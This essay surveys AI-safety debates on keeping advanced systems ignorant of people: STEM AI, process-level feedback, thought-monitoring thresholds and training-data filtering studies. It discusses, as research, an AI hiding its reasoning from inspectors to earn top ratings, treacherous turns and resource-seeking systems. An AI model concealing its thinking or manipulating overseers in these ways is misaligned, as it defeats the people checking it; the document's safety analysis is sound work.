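It probably is, if its overseers can tell when it starts thinking about people. Nobody knows how to do that reliably yet, but Garrabrant thought it would be much easier than telling harmless thoughts about people from dangerous ones. He explained why in a February 2021 conversation with Shah, which Bensinger published that August.

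### Where to draw the line

Garrabrant had in mind overseers who check what a machine produces and also look inside it to see what it is thinking about while it works.

Garrabrant guessed that with twenty years of real effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about people. He had no hope that they would learn to tell whether a system was modeling its overseers to help them or to manipulate them. In either case, the system might, for instance, predict what an overseer would believe after reading a certain message. He therefore wanted to keep the system thinking about subjects like physics and not about people at all.

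Suppose a monitoring tool gives every thought a score, and the scores for each kind of thought form a bell curve. If thoughts about people score five standard deviations higher on average than thoughts about physics, an alarm set to catch 99 percent of thoughts about people also goes off for about 4 in 1,000 thoughts about physics. But if manipulative thoughts score only half a standard deviation higher on average than harmless thoughts about people, an alarm set to catch 99 percent of the manipulative ones also goes off for about 97 percent of the harmless ones. Overseers who stopped the system at every alarm would in effect ban nearly all thinking about people.

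Garrabrant still believed that a small change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them, but he now cared more about whether an overseer could tell the two apart.

Christiano thought there was a fairly sharp difference. In a comment on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he described four ways an AI might behave while people inspect its thoughts. It might ignore the inspection, try to think in ways that look good, try to hide that it is doing so and fail, or hide it successfully. The inspectors rate each of the first three lower than the one before, but they rate successful concealment highest because they see nothing wrong. An AI that becomes slightly dishonest therefore gets worse ratings, which might push it back toward honesty, although Christiano didn't think developers could rely on this.

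His example gives some reason to hope that training favors honesty, but it doesn't help the overseers much, because the AI that deceives them gets its high rating only if they can't see what it is doing.

### How overseers teach a system about people

Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its work comes close to manipulation, though he was much more optimistic about oversight in general. At first he argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its job, not its training. On his scale from 0 to 10, a physics system would score low even if people trained it by amplification, in which an AI learns to imitate a person working with copies of an AI.

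Garrabrant answered that people in amplification have to oversee the system's reasoning as well as do physics. He thought the oversight would bring in "the richness of being human" even if the physics didn't.

Shah restated the point as a difference between feedback on results and *process-level feedback*, which is feedback on how a system reached its answer. Suppose a system designs bridges. A simulator can test whether a bridge holds, and the result depends on physics. If an engineer also marks each step of the system's reasoning as sensible or not, her marks depend partly on what she finds clear, what she is used to and what she overlooks, so the system learns about her as well as about bridges.

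Shah estimated that process-level feedback would give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he admitted he had made up the number. For a system that worked in sales or marketing, he thought the feedback would add about 1 percent. Both figures can be right if the feedback adds a similar amount of information in each case. For example, an extra 900 units would multiply a total of 100 by ten but increase a total of 90,000 by 1 percent.

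He said he had not appreciated this point before the conversation. It creates an awkward choice for developers, because checking a system's reasoning is one of the best ways to keep it safe but also teaches the system about the people doing the checking. Developers could use amplification or debate and reward only results, but Shah and Garrabrant agreed that this would lose most of the benefit. Debate, for example, would become a two-player game much like AlphaZero's.

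Garrabrant hoped that a careful form of amplification might escape the problem. He thought that if the people followed strict procedures for breaking a physics problem into parts, "well-intentioned aliens" could replace them and the method would work almost as well. The system would then learn how to break up problems without learning much about humans. Donald Hobson, who was in the audience, objected that information would leak through side channels even if the people were only solving equations. Garrabrant accepted this in theory but thought developers might get something very useful before the leaks mattered.

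### Hubinger's STEM AI

The kind of system Garrabrant wanted already had a name, STEM AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes it as a model that developers train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers also use transparency tools, which show what is happening inside a network, to make sure the model isn't modeling anything else. Hubinger expected such a system to be much less able to trick people.

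| Criterion | Question | Assessment of STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would people like a system that perfectly pursued its training objective? | Probably not |
| Inner alignment | Can training ensure that the system pursues what its developers intended? | Unclear, though leaving out people may help |
| Training competitiveness | Could a developer with a reasonable lead train it and keep the lead? | Depends on how well machine learning handles science compared with other fields, such as language |
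| Performance competitiveness | Would it do the jobs people want advanced AI to do? | Many jobs would be out of reach, but the scientific gains could be enormous |

Hubinger expected that the best possible problem solver, even one that only solves equations, would have aims that brought it into conflict with people. It might, for instance, aim to acquire their computers. The safety of STEM AI therefore depends on making sure that training doesn't produce such a system.

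Forbidding a model to think about the outside world isn't enough, because it could build another model that does. Yudkowsky had seen the same problem with the behaviorist genie. Hubinger suggested that developers try to ensure either that the model contains no internal search for ways to reach a goal, or that any such search is *myopic*, meaning it chooses each answer by a fixed standard and ignores the answer's later effects. He thought either would be easier without models of people, since a system that models agents may be more likely to become an agent itself.

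He thought STEM AI might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, through work on problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology. But it was the only one of his eleven proposals that could not help with AI safety research, which requires thinking about people and what they want.

This could leave the world worse off. If a STEM AI designed computer chips that were a hundred times faster, everyone could build more powerful AI without knowing any more about how to control it. Hubinger suggested concentrating on technologies that might help with safety, such as emulating a human brain, but he wasn't sure this would be possible or would help.

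### Would such a system be enough?

Garrabrant thought that developers might be able to build a powerful scientific AI without models of people, that it might be safer than the alternatives, and that it might be enough to save the world. He gave a moderate probability that it would be much easier to make safe, and a small probability that it would be enough. If the three claims were independent and each had a one in four chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 1 in 64. Garrabrant thought the combined chance was still large enough for the approach to deserve a lot of attention, particularly because so few people were working on it.

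Shah was a little more pessimistic about each claim. He agreed that AI could do some superhuman science without learning from people, and gave AlphaFold as an example. But he would have bet against a system learning to reason well about science in general that way, because reasoning is much easier to learn from people than to rediscover.

The last claim was the hardest to defend. When Steve Byrnes asked for a plausible way such a system could help, besides inventing brain scanning, Garrabrant said he had no good story that fit the physics of our world. He could only describe a different world, in which solving one hard mathematical puzzle would give unlimited computing power. That example shows that the idea is possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a plan. Another listener, Joe Collman, pointed out that a group could use advanced technology to take over the world and still not know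 how to make AI safe.

The two men also compared the dangers of two kinds of system. A system that doesn't learn reasoning from people has to discover it through something like evolution, and may think in ways nobody can follow. A system that learns from people's feedback may reason in more familiar ways, but overseers can no longer keep it safe by forbidding it to think about people at all. Garrabrant at first suggested that the second danger might be greater. He later withdrew this and said only that the dangers were different in kind, so researchers should try to reduce both.

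Shah thought the answer depended on how intelligent the system was. If it was somewhat more intelligent than people, he considered STEM AI less risky than amplification. A *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it can successfully turn against its makers, requires an understanding of people that STEM AI would lack.

He was far more afraid of STEM AI if its intelligence could grow without limit. A system with goals would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It might learn about them very quickly, and its makers would not have trained it to want to help them. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to use such a system forever, and that at some point people would have to get human values into the future anyway.

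Considering the whole plan and not just the risk, Shah judged amplification "many orders of magnitude more likely to work" than the plan without human models, and said "many" meant more than two. If amplification had a 50 percent chance of working, for example, the other plan would have less than half of 1 percent. Garrabrant, who didn't expect any known plan to work, wanted to keep several options open. Shah preferred a plan that was likely to work and could cut the risk in half.

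Afterward, Shah was slightly more interested in avoiding human models, but he still would not have put resources into it. He did think it was worth steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

### Agents in general

A ban on thinking about people might not be broad enough. A listener called Gurkenglas asked about a system that knows nothing about humans but understands decision theory, the study of how any agent should choose. Such a system might attack whoever is running it, even without knowing what kind of creature that is.

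Garrabrant found AI reasoning about agents in general "already scary, but not as scary" as AI reasoning about people. Shah said that developers who wanted to exclude all reasoning that could help with a treacherous turn should probably also exclude reasoning about agents in general.

That would make the system even less useful. Gurkenglas thought a system might only need to reason about decisions to help with AI safety, which would get around Hubinger's objection that STEM AI can't do such research. Garrabrant also worried that a system might have to think about agents to do anything very powerful. For example, a system that decides how to divide its time among ten calculations is already a little like an agent. He didn't know which parts of agency were unavoidable and considered this a serious gap in his understanding.

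Yudkowsky's later list of design principles, *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, includes the advice "Actually just don't model other minds at all." One reason is that an accurate model of a mind that resists correction must itself resist correction, and that model might affect the rest of the system.

The list also recommends *whitelisting*, which means specifying what a system may think about instead of what it may not. A designer who bans thoughts about people might forget to ban thoughts about "whatever controls the power supply," but wouldn't have to foresee that problem if the system were permitted to think only about geometry, heat and mechanical stress.

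Another principle, *conceptual legibility*, explains why oversight and knowledge of people are so hard to separate. If a system thinks in concepts that its operators can describe briefly, they can inspect its thoughts directly. Otherwise the system has to explain itself, which means choosing words that will bring the operators to understand. To do that well, it needs a model of them.

The list treats ignorance of minds as insufficient protection. It also recommends safeguards that would still work if the designers tried to keep the system ignorant of minds and failed.

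### Hiding people from the system

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano considered a different reason to keep a system ignorant about people. He wanted AI to answer questions honestly, but a system can also do well in training by predicting what a person would say. Suppose people write the answer key for 1,000 training questions and get 30 wrong. A perfect predictor of people scores 1,000, which is 30 more than a perfectly honest system. If developers hide enough information about people, predicting their answers becomes harder than answering honestly, and the system may learn honesty instead.

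He doubted this would work. Anything people have made reveals something about how they think, and a system could use this to predict their answers. Developers also can't hide the training questions, which may contain enough information for the system to work out how people see the world.

More generally, he distrusted "security through obscurity," in which safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. He strongly preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people well, and said he wasn't yet desperate enough to rely on hiding information.

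Developers who withhold information about people from a system also need to check that it hasn't learned about people anyway. Garrabrant compared this to checking that a program for scoring loan applicants doesn't use their race. A bank could train a second program, the *adversary*, to guess each applicant's race from the first program's internal calculations. The bank could then adjust the first program until the adversary did no better than chance.

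The method works for race because race varies from one applicant to the next, but according to the discussion under Christiano's post, it doesn't work for a fixed fact such as "people enjoy praise." An adversary that has already learned this fact will state it correctly whether or not the system has learned it. If developers keep the fact from the adversary, or give it little time to learn, the system may still store the fact in a form that the adversary can't read.

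Measuring mutual information runs into the same problem. It measures how much the system's internal state reduces uncertainty about people, but a fixed fact has no uncertainty to reduce, so the result is zero even for a system that has read every psychology textbook. Garrabrant thought overseers needed something like "logical mutual information," which nobody has invented yet. Until then, overseers could at least test for facts that vary, such as which operator typed a message.

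### Filtering the training data

Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by removing information before training starts, which is more reliable than training a finished model to avoid a subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on what happens inside AI models, cites an argument that training a model to avoid a subject often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

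In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training text to try to make language models that anyone could download but that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter looked for words on a blocklist and passed about 92 percent of the documents in the main body of training text. The strictest version discarded every document the filter flagged. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which cut the share discarded at that stage from about 9 percent to 5. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

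O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but no better than chance on one test of the excluded knowledge. When the researchers then tried to teach them that knowledge, the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

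In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to limit models' medical ability by removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Their largest models learned medicine about as poorly as if they had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is some evidence against the fear that more capable systems will reconstruct whatever their makers withhold.

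Filtering knowledge of people out of training data would be much harder than filtering out medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It has been less successful against general tendencies such as toxic language, and models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. Some knowledge of people is precise, and a filter could remove textbooks on persuasion. But much of it is spread through nearly everything people write, including novels, customer complaints and physics lectures.

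A token filter might keep a lecture's equations and delete the lecturer's remark that students usually find a result surprising. But the order of the examples would still suggest what beginners find difficult. Developers who removed every such clue about people would be left with little besides formulas, measurements and uncommented code.

Companies filter training text for other purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text for Beam, a language model. This may keep Beam from learning somebody's address, but it doesn't stop Beam from learning how people think.

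A filtered model can also learn from what its users tell it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another AI and found that the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Similarly, an engineer who tells a STEM AI that the committee is nervous about costs has taught it something about the committee. But operators could also use this to give a system only the few facts about people that a job requires and erase them afterward, much as Drexler suggested in 2015.

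Even perfect filtering doesn't determine how easily a model could learn the missing subject later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can have zero mutual information with the excluded text and still be well placed to learn from similar text. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers could make the subject harder to learn by using the excluded text during training instead of discarding it. With either approach, a scientific AI that interacted with people after training might soon learn about them.

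### Removing goals and keeping the knowledge

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would rather remove a system's goals than its knowledge of people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system designed to have no goals of its own in the world. To keep goals from developing, its designers could train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world. They could also restrict it to counterfactual questions like those Armstrong's counterfactual oracle answers.

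The restriction applies to goals, so a Scientist AI could know a great deal about people. One of its intended uses is to help researchers safely build even more intelligent AI, a job Hubinger thought STEM AI could never do. Its overseers would have to watch for signs that it was pursuing a goal, rather than for thoughts about people.

Overseers may also find it hard to tell whether a system is searching for the best action only to answer a question or to serve a goal of its own. Hubinger raised this difficulty when he assessed *microscope AI*, in which people train a system only to predict and then study what it has learned. If someone asks such a system what a politician should do to win an election, it probably has to search for the best action in order to answer.

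If a Scientist AI developed goals, it would already know enough about its readers to start manipulating them, whereas a STEM AI would have to learn about people first, which might give its overseers time to notice.
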